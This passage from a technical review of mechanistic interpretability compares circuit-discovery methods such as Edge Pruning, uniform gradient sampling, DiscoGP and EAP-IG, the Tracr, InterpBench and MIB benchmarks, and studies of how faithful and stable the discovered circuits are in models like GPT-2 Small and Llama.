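| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction (%) | Accuracy with examples (%) |
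|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

Each circuit has under 0.04 per cent of the edges and comes within 3 percentage points of the full model on its own kind of prompt. The shared edges make up 62.7 per cent of the smaller circuit, more than 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model solves the task in much the same way with either prompt. However, the drops in the last row show that the shared edges are missing something.

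Each of these searches ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100s. The resulting circuits still had more than a thousand edges, too many to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues described one pair of heads that seem to link each operator to the values on either side of it, but they did not test this with interventions.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson instead train edge gates by giving each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit and adjusting these probabilities to reduce the expected loss. The slope of the expected loss with respect to one edge's θ is the difference in loss between keeping and removing that edge, averaged over random choices for all the other edges. ACDC measures the same kind of difference, but only for the circuit it has reached when it tests the edge.

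Measuring the difference directly would take separate passes for every edge. Li and Janson avoid this by using the idea behind integrated gradients, which is that averaging a slope over the whole range gives the exact change. Suppose the loss depends on an edge's gate α as (1 − α)². Removing the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at α = 1 is zero, so a gradient taken there misses the effect. If α is instead a random number between 0 and 1, the slope −2(1 − α) averages −1, which is exactly the change in loss from opening the gate.

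Uniform gradient sampling applies this to many edges at once. For each prompt, an edge's gate takes

- a random value between 0 and 1, with probability θ(1 − θ)
- the value 1, with probability θ − θ(1 − θ)/2
- the value 0 otherwise

Only the partly open gates provide gradients for updating θ. An undecided edge with θ = 0.5 is partly open in a quarter of the draws, while an edge with θ = 0.95 is partly open in fewer than 5 per cent. The method assumes that partly open gates don't distort each other's gradients much, which becomes more plausible as training settles more edges.

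On IOI with counterfactual ablation, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. It also did better than EAP and hard concrete gates on edges at every circuit size, on both IOI and Greater-Than. After 10,000 training batches, hard concrete gates left many edges undecided, while uniform gradient sampling left only a handful. Li and Janson did not test Edge Pruning, which adds sender gates and a rising target to the hard concrete method.

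### Learning the replacement value

Mask training also made it practical to use optimal ablation on whole circuits. Optimal ablation learns the constant that replaces a component's output, because a poor replacement adds error beyond that caused by losing the component's information. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier can do no better than assign 50 per cent to each label, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier assigns all the probability to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

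They prove that no other uninformative replacement does less damage. A replacement drawn at random, independently of the input, has an expected loss equal to the average loss of the constants it might take, and the best constant can't be worse than that average.

The best constants depend on which edges remain in the circuit. ACDC and EAP would have to refit them for every candidate circuit, but gradient descent can train the constants and the gates together. Li and Janson use one constant per part for all of that part's removed edges. A separate constant for each edge would also contain no information about the input, but it would add many more trainable numbers and might let the circuit compute things the model can't. Li and Janson also use the same constant at every token position, so the method needs no matched corrupted prompts.

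For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a KL divergence 32 per cent lower than counterfactual ablation and 62 per cent lower than mean ablation. The proof guarantees some improvement over mean ablation when both methods ablate the same parts. It does not extend to counterfactual ablation, because counterfactual activations can carry information about the original prompt.

Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the hand-traced circuits and the best circuits found by search. With the other kinds of ablation, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-traced IOI circuit had 84 to 85 per cent lower KL divergence. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent lower KL divergence. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because careful researchers had presumably included the important parts. However, for GPT-2 Small the constants amount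 to about 19,000 trained numbers. They carry no information about the current prompt, but they could put the circuit in a state where it does the task more easily than it would inside the model.

### Masking weights as well as edges

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (since retitled *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*), object to any use of corrupted activations, because an edge "removed" this way still carries most of what it carried before. On IOI, they found that an edge's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts have an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.597 for the clean prompt and an unrelated sentence.

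Their method, DiscoGP, uses zeros instead, and puts gates on individual weights as well as on edges. It trains both sets of gates on three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is low if the circuit gives the full model's answer.
- The completeness loss is low if the rest of the model, without the circuit, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.
- The sparsity loss is the expected share of weights and edges that remain.

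Yu and colleagues tested the circuits on IOI in GPT-2 Small with everything else set to zero. The last column gives the accuracy of the model after deleting the circuit, and guessing between the two names gives 50 per cent:

| Method | Edges kept (%) | Weights kept (%) | Circuit accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.45 | 100 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Mask on weights | 100 | 1.87 | 98.4 | 50.0 |
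| DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97 | 100 | 100 | 57.5 |
| DiscoGP, both | 2.03 | 1.79 | 100 | 49.2 |

ACDC's circuit does no better than guessing, partly because the two methods require different things of a circuit. ACDC selects the parts that respond to the difference between two prompts, and the corrupted activations can supply the rest, such as recognising that a name comes next. When zeros replace those activations, the circuit has to perform the whole task itself, which probably explains why DiscoGP's circuit includes every MLP and more of the early heads than the hand-traced circuit does. The high cosine similarity doesn't settle the dispute either, because the matched prompts are designed to isolate the small difference between the two activations.

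Researchers have since used DiscoGP outside language models, for example in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026).

### Shortlisting edges with gradient scores

Since EAP takes seconds, Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running it before Edge Pruning, much as Syed and colleagues had recommended running it before ACDC. Gu, Nair and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They used a lenient EAP threshold to discard the least promising edges, converted the remaining scores into starting values for the gates, and then trained the gates as usual. These are their results for IOI circuits with about 6 per cent of GPT-2 Small's edges, where agreement refers to the hand-traced circuit:

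| Method | Agreement | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The hybrid took 46 per cent less time than Edge Pruning and found circuits of nearly the same quality. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, whereas EAP alone dropped some of them when producing a small circuit. These heads change what the name movers attend to, and their individual scores are low. The lenient threshold kept them in the candidate circuit, and they proved necessary during training. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model, and did not tune the threshold. The hybrid could still discard an edge before training if EAP scores it near zero.

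In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept all the edges and used EAP-IG scores only to set the gates' starting values. Compared with EAP-IG alone, this clearly raised one of two benchmark measures for GPT-2 Small but not for the newer Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The other measure got slightly worse for both models.

### Interactions between edges

Training the gates jointly has an advantage over scoring each edge separately. If a component computes max(a, b), EAP can discard both inputs, but a trained mask is penalized for doing so because closing both gates raises the loss. The S-inhibition heads are probably a similar case in a real model, and the large differences in KL divergence on IOI also suggest that interactions matter.

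But the sparsity penalty still pushes training to close one of the two gates, so the circuit will be faithful but incomplete, as with ACDC. DiscoGP addresses this with a completeness loss. If the circuit contains only a, the rest of the model can still do the task with b, so the loss stays high until the circuit has both. However, the loss also rewards including any edge whose removal breaks the model in general, even if that edge is unrelated to the task.

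### Settings and shortcuts

The results also depend on many settings. For the list-reversing program, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to regularise too much or too little until they increased the number of training steps to 6,000. Mondorf and colleagues searched over ten settings with about 17,500 possible combinations and chose different values for each pair of model and task. A researcher studying a new behaviour can tune the settings for faithfulness and size, but neither measure shows whether the model uses that circuit.

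The choice of loss affects how much the learned mask can vary between runs. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different random seeds. When they replaced KL divergence with a loss based only on the right answer, the circuits became smaller (320 edges on average instead of 499) and slightly more accurate. But the least similar pair of circuits shared only 6 per cent of their combined edges, compared with 34 per cent under KL divergence. Apparently, more small subgraphs can pick the right name than can reproduce the model's whole output.

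One of these subgraphs has three edges. Chen and colleagues found it by taking the 11 edges common to many DiscoGP circuits and trying every smaller combination of them. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which in the full model attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit. In the three-edge circuit, its query and key receive nothing from the prompt, so it must attend to all words equally. It then probably lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut, using a head that normally lowers that answer's logit. Deleting all three edges lowered the model's accuracy from 100 to 31.2 per cent, so the model does depend on them,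 though not necessarily to count names.

Bhaskar and colleagues offer some evidence that Edge Pruning's circuits reflect the model better than this. They removed each circuit edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. On all four tasks, every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the effects of removing it from each were nearly proportional. Some other edges mattered a little to the circuit and not at all to the model, perhaps because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. The test covers only edges inside the circuit, so it can't detect parts of the mechanism that the mask left out. Bhaskar and colleagues advise using the full model to check anything learned from a circuit.

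## Comparing methods on known circuits and shared benchmarks

Researchers can check whether a method finds the edges a model uses only if they already know those edges. Early comparisons relied on hand-traced circuits, which were poor references because they could omit parts of the mechanism and, in the Docstring case, failed at the task. Tracing a circuit also takes so much work that researchers kept testing new methods on the same few examples. One way to avoid these problems is to choose a circuit first and then build a model that implements it.

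### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's parts can do. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token position separately, like an MLP. A select-aggregate operation picks which positions each position reads from and averages their values, like an attention head. For example, a position that reads from two others holding 10 and 20 receives 15.

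Their main example computes the share of x's seen so far. Given "xacx", the program marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-built blocks.
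4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each one runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give each quantity its own dimensions of the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share. One MLP and one attention head perform the whole computation, so anyone can identify the correct circuit from the program.

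Unlike a trained model, such a model has mostly zero weights and activations, and it lacks the rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply in each layer. If an unused part already outputs zero, setting it to zero changes nothing. This may be why ACDC recovered two compiled circuits perfectly with zero ablation, though it did poorly on IOI with the same method. Lindner and colleagues also compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned projection, but parts that were entirely zero stayed that way.

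### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used gradient descent to train transformers that follow a given program. It built on interchange intervention training, a method by Geiger and colleagues that assigns each step of the program to a part of the network. Training copies the value of one step from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the program and the network, and penalizes the network if its output differs from the program's.

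This leaves a loophole. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned part outputs that. Two unassigned parts output x and −x, which cancel. The network's output is always correct, and swapping the assigned part's value always has the predicted effect. But swapping the value of just one unassigned part changes the output, so the network depends on a part that is missing from the answer key.

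Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a loss. During training, they replaced an unassigned part's value with its value on another input and penalised any change in the output. They trained their main models until the networks passed every swap test on held-out inputs, for both assigned and unassigned parts. However, an unassigned part can still contribute a constant, so zero-ablating it may still harm the model's performance.

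InterpBench contains 86 of these models. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, another 59 follow programs from an existing collection, and the last follows a simplified IOI circuit. The models have more heads than their programs need, so a search has extra heads to reject. To test how realistic the models were, Gupta and colleagues ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. On eleven tasks, the resulting changes in accuracy were closer to an ordinarily trained model's than a compiled model's were.

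They then compared discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing over nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas earlier tests on hand-traced circuits had not settled which was better. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC. Plain EAP did poorly, although it had beaten ACDC on average when Syed and colleagues scored both against hand-traced circuits.

Known circuits have other uses too. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a graph neural network on labelled circuits to predict the circuit of a model it has not seen. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do, an ability that scores for finding the right edges don't measure.

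### What built-in circuits leave out

Each of these models does one small task, whereas a language model does many with the same weights and may represent more features than its activations have dimensions. Gupta and colleagues did not test methods for finding features, because their models have too few features to show this effect.

The training of InterpBench models also discourages some features that make ordinary circuits hard to find. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. In an InterpBench model, a backup that hid the effect of a swap would raise the loss. The circuits also fit into whole heads and MLPs because the designers assigned them that way. A high score shows that a method can find circuits of this kind, but not that ordinary models contain them.

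### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, went back to ordinary models, where nobody knows the correct circuit, and standardised the rest of the comparison. One track of the benchmark scores circuits, and a separate track tests learned features. The circuit track has four tasks:

| Task | Example | Change in the corrupted prompt | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
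| IOI | A sentence about Nick and John that ends with "Nick offered a nail to" | "Bob" replaces "Nick" in the ending | All four |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | Different numbers | Llama-3.1 |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | Different answer order or letters | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC (school science) | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options | Different answer order or letters | Gemma-2 (easy set), Llama-3.1 (both sets) |

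The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Mueller and colleagues paired each model only with tasks it can do, and GPT-2 Small can do only IOI. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them heavily, and the other two tasks because hardly anyone had. If the benchmark used only familiar tasks, progress on it might come from tuning methods to those tasks.

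Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, because the corruption partly defines the task. For example, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the search is for whatever helps the model rank the right name above a random name.

Researchers develop methods on public data, then upload either edge scores or finished circuits of nine sizes for testing on a private set. The private IOI prompts use all new names and objects. Some test sets are small, and the multiple-choice one has only 50 questions.

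### Two ways to score a faithfulness curve

MIB scores a method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. If m is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Mueller and colleagues plot f against the share of edges kept and summarise the curve in two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better.

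Two invented methods show how the numbers can disagree:

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, method A | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| f, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Each area is a sum of strips, and the area of a strip is its width times its average height. For method A:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.22

CMD = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.32

For method B:

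CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10

One method can win on CPR while another wins on CMD. As long as a curve stays at or below 1, the two areas add up to 1 and rank methods identically. The rankings can differ when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as IOI's negative name movers. Outperforming the full model improves a circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it.

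The two measures also use different circuits. Circuits for CPR keep the edges with the highest signed scores, while circuits for CMD keep those with the highest absolute scores. A method can therefore do well on CMD even if it often gets the signs wrong.

Neither measure gives much weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 2 per cent of the edges cover only a fiftieth of the horizontal axis, so if faithfulness stays between 0 and 1 there, differences in that range can change the gap between two methods' scores by at most 0.02. Yet the hand-traced IOI circuit has only about 3 per cent of GPT-2 Small's edges, and circuits that a person could study in full are smaller still.

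### Results on indirect object identification

These are the results on the public IOI test set. The last column comes from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained in the style of InterpBench, with a known IOI circuit. It gives the AUC for recovering the correct edges:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
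| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The random scores serve as a baseline. A circuit that does nothing until it has half the edges and then improves linearly has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. EAP's CPR of 0.26 on Qwen is therefore no better than chance.

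On GPT-2, exact patching, EAP, EAP-IG and learned masks have nearly the same CMD scores. A gap of 0.01 could easily hide differences between their smallest circuits. On Qwen, the same methods' scores range from 0.01 to 0.49.

The learned masks come from uniform gradient sampling, which trains a circuit to match the full model's output. On both models their CMD is close to zero and their CPR close to 1. Mueller and colleagues find the lower CPR unsurprising, since the training doesn't select for parts that only help.

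Averaged over all tasks and models, EAP-IG on inputs did best on both measures. But plain EAP recovered the known circuit slightly better and did better on the harder ARC questions, with a CMD of 0.18 against 0.22. All these scores were measured using corrupted activations for ablation, which favours methods that also use them during the search. When EAP used mean ablation during the search instead, its CMD on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29.

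### Why exact patching lost to its approximation

Exact patching measures the effects that EAP estimates, yet its CMD on Qwen was over three times as high. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, which makes its averages noisier. It also changes one edge at a time, and the effects of single changes may poorly predict what happens when a test removes thousands of edges together.

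Scoring edges one at a time can't explain the gap by itself, because EAP does that too, and learned masks, which consider many edges together, did not perform best. The smaller sample is a simpler explanation. Running every method on the same prompts would show how much sample size matters. Until then, the Qwen result is weak evidence that approximate scores are better than exact ones. Exact patching did even worse at recovering the known circuit, scoring below random.

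### Why circuits of nodes scored badly

MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small has 409 of these, or 1.3 per cent of the model's total, so including even one would exceed every circuit size limit up to 1 per cent. Mueller and colleagues therefore scored single dimensions of a node's output, each of which counts as a small fraction of the node's edges. The measured size of the resulting circuits still included connections they might not need, while an edge method could keep one connection and drop the rest.

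Part of the poor result therefore comes from how MIB measures size. The result also varies by task. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, node attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG on inputs.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

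Mondorf and colleagues combined methods in case each was biased towards different parts of the model. Their hybrid entry averages four scores for every edge, from EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning with gates that start from EAP-IG scores. A gate shows how important an edge is but not whether it helps or hurts, so they took the sign either from EAP-IG or from the gradient with respect to the gate. Simple averaging worked better than taking the highest or lowest score.

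Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they used them to select edges. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest-scoring edges and the rest with edges whose scores were largest in absolute value. They also replaced the usual greedy construction with integer programming, which searches for the best overall selection under a size limit. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

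On the private test set, the main entries compare with the baselines as follows (MC is multiple choice):

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen MC | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid (Mondorf) | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
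| Edge selection (Nikankin) | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Paths (Brunello) | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

The hybrid had the highest CPR in all three settings, though it was barely ahead of exact patching on GPT-2. Arad and colleagues report a wider gap on GPT-2 because their baseline figures match MIB's public results. Mondorf and colleagues had also tuned the Edge Pruning component to minimise CMD minus CPR on validation data, so it had an advantage over untuned baselines.

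Arad and colleagues single out Nikankin's entry for its CMD scores, although most of its gains over EAP-IG were 0.01 or 0.02. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's. The path method worked well only on GPT-2. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one depends on the measure. They did not compare running times.

### The best scores by late 2026

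In 2026, Edin and colleagues reported much higher CPR scores for GIM, which changes the backward pass to account for interactions. Averaged over all eleven model-task pairs on the public test set, GIM scored 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.93 for EAP. The largest gain was on multiple-choice questions with Qwen, where GIM scored 2.47 and the hybrid 1.22. On IOI with GPT-2, exact patching still scored slightly higher than GIM, 2.30 to 2.24. The paper's table leaves out node methods, and the node score of 1.87 on multiple-choice questions with Llama is higher than GIM's 1.65.

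On CMD, GIM was about level with EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for a ranking by absolute score. A very high CPR is also an odd goal for an explanation. GIM scored 3.54 on IOI with Gemma-2, which means that its circuits favour the right name about three and a half times as strongly as the full model does, averaged over circuit sizes.

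The strongest later CMD result comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which tested RelP on Llama-3.1. RelP had the lowest CMD on three of the five tasks and the second lowest on the other two. Plain EAP had already reached 0.01 on IOI and arithmetic with this model, which left little room for improvement on those tasks, so further progress on CMD has to come from harder ones such as ARC.

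### Common tooling

Benchmarks rank methods on a fixed set of tasks, but most researchers want to study a behaviour of their own. CircuitKIT, a library that Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, is meant to help them do that. Its thirteen algorithms all save their scores in the same format, so a researcher can switch algorithms without rewriting the rest of the analysis. The library can create corrupted prompts from a user's data, for instance by swapping a named person or place for another of the same type. By default, it discards pairs of original and corrupted prompts whose token counts differ.

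CircuitKIT runs six checks on a finished circuit. Two measure faithfulness, one by patching in corrupted activations outside the circuit and the other by ablating everything outside it. The remaining four repeat the search on different prompts, try other corruptions, compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, and test it on a related task.

Seth and colleagues have tested six of the thirteen algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, on four families of models. They have validated the other seven, including RelP, only on IOI in GPT-2. The thirteen don't include Edge Pruning or GIM, which Edin and colleagues distribute as a separate package.

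## How stable the discovered circuits are

MIB fixes the prompts, the corruptions and the ablation so that only the discovery method varies. A researcher studying a new behaviour has to choose all of these, often without a strong reason to prefer one option. If another sample of prompts or another replacement value gives a different circuit, it is unclear which one, if any, explains the model.

### One circuit, many scores

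Even a fixed circuit can get very different faithfulness scores depending on how it is tested. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that go into a faithfulness test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then varied the test on the hand-traced IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes with mean values at specific token positions and measured 87 per cent. Other reasonable choices moved the score, in some cases above 100 per cent or below 0:

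- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. With specific token positions, the median was well over 100 per cent, although this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis about the model.
- Replacing nodes with their values on another prompt instead of a mean lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position lowered it.
- Computing the mean over more three-name prompts raised it.

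The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98 per cent. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average 538 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing, which also gives the lower score on IOI.

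An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. In the compiled model that computes the share of x's, one edge carries only token positions to the attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with activations from other prompts, which helps explain ACDC's poor scores in that setting. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for the ablation,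 ACDC and edge versions of both pruning baselines recovered the circuits of both compiled models perfectly.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with three yes-or-no tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. With the tolerance they chose, a circuit passes if its share is between 40 and 60 per cent.
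- Independence: after the circuit is deleted, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models:

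| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, share of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled, list reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than and IOI, failed all of Shi and colleagues' tests. About half of the Greater-Than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Some of the removable IOI edges are probably untested edges from Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit.

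A circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt also fails the equivalence test, even though the difference may not matter to a researcher. A circuit with large errors in both directions can pass. Circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences.

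In easier comparisons, the published IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. So these circuits contained important parts of the model, but they also included unnecessary parts, omitted necessary ones, or both.

### Repeating the search

These studies tested finished circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) instead repeated the search for circuits, mostly with EAP-IG. They ran it on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, using GPT-2 Small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2.

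To simulate sampling variation, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement (a bootstrap) and searched for a circuit using each one. They also generated new prompts and reworded existing ones. They measured agreement between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

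| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Freshly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. Resampling destabilized them more than fresh prompts did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing fresh data. The last row is hard to compare with the others, since Méloux and colleagues did not reword the agreement prompts, and circuits for that task had high error in the instruction-tuned Llama model (0.73 to 0.76, depending on the settings).

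Changing the settings had larger effects. Seven configurations were tested on the instruction-tuned Llama model, and the circuit from each was compared with the most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, the circuit from one version of EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit. On IOI, the circuit from a simpler gradient method had an overlap of 0.071.

However, these circuits were tiny. The two on Greater-Than had 10 and 28 edges, so their index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger had contained the smaller. The two on IOI had 9 and 6 edges and shared one. The 9-edge circuit also disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce the model's behaviour can differ in many ways, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how much faithful circuits vary.

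Seth and colleagues describe the circuits that EAP and EAP-IG find as highly stable across resampled data. Their toolkit stores scores for nodes or neurons, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared edges. The two reports may not conflict, because two circuits can include the same heads but connect them differently.

*Beyond Patching* tries to build stability into the score. It averages the gradients for each prompt over several paraphrases, then ranks heads and MLP weight matrices by the gradient directions the prompts share. In GPT-2 Small, the heads it ranked highest for IOI all belonged to the published circuit. But the method doesn't select edges, where most of the disagreement between discovered circuits occurs.

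Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much circuits overlap across at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean overlap index is above 0.8.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap would matter less if the differing circuits did the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model should then predict the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture, while the rule for the task stayed the same. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time.

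The table gives the overlap between circuits and the accuracy of each circuit on its own kind of words and on the others:

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy, own words | Accuracy, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
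| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

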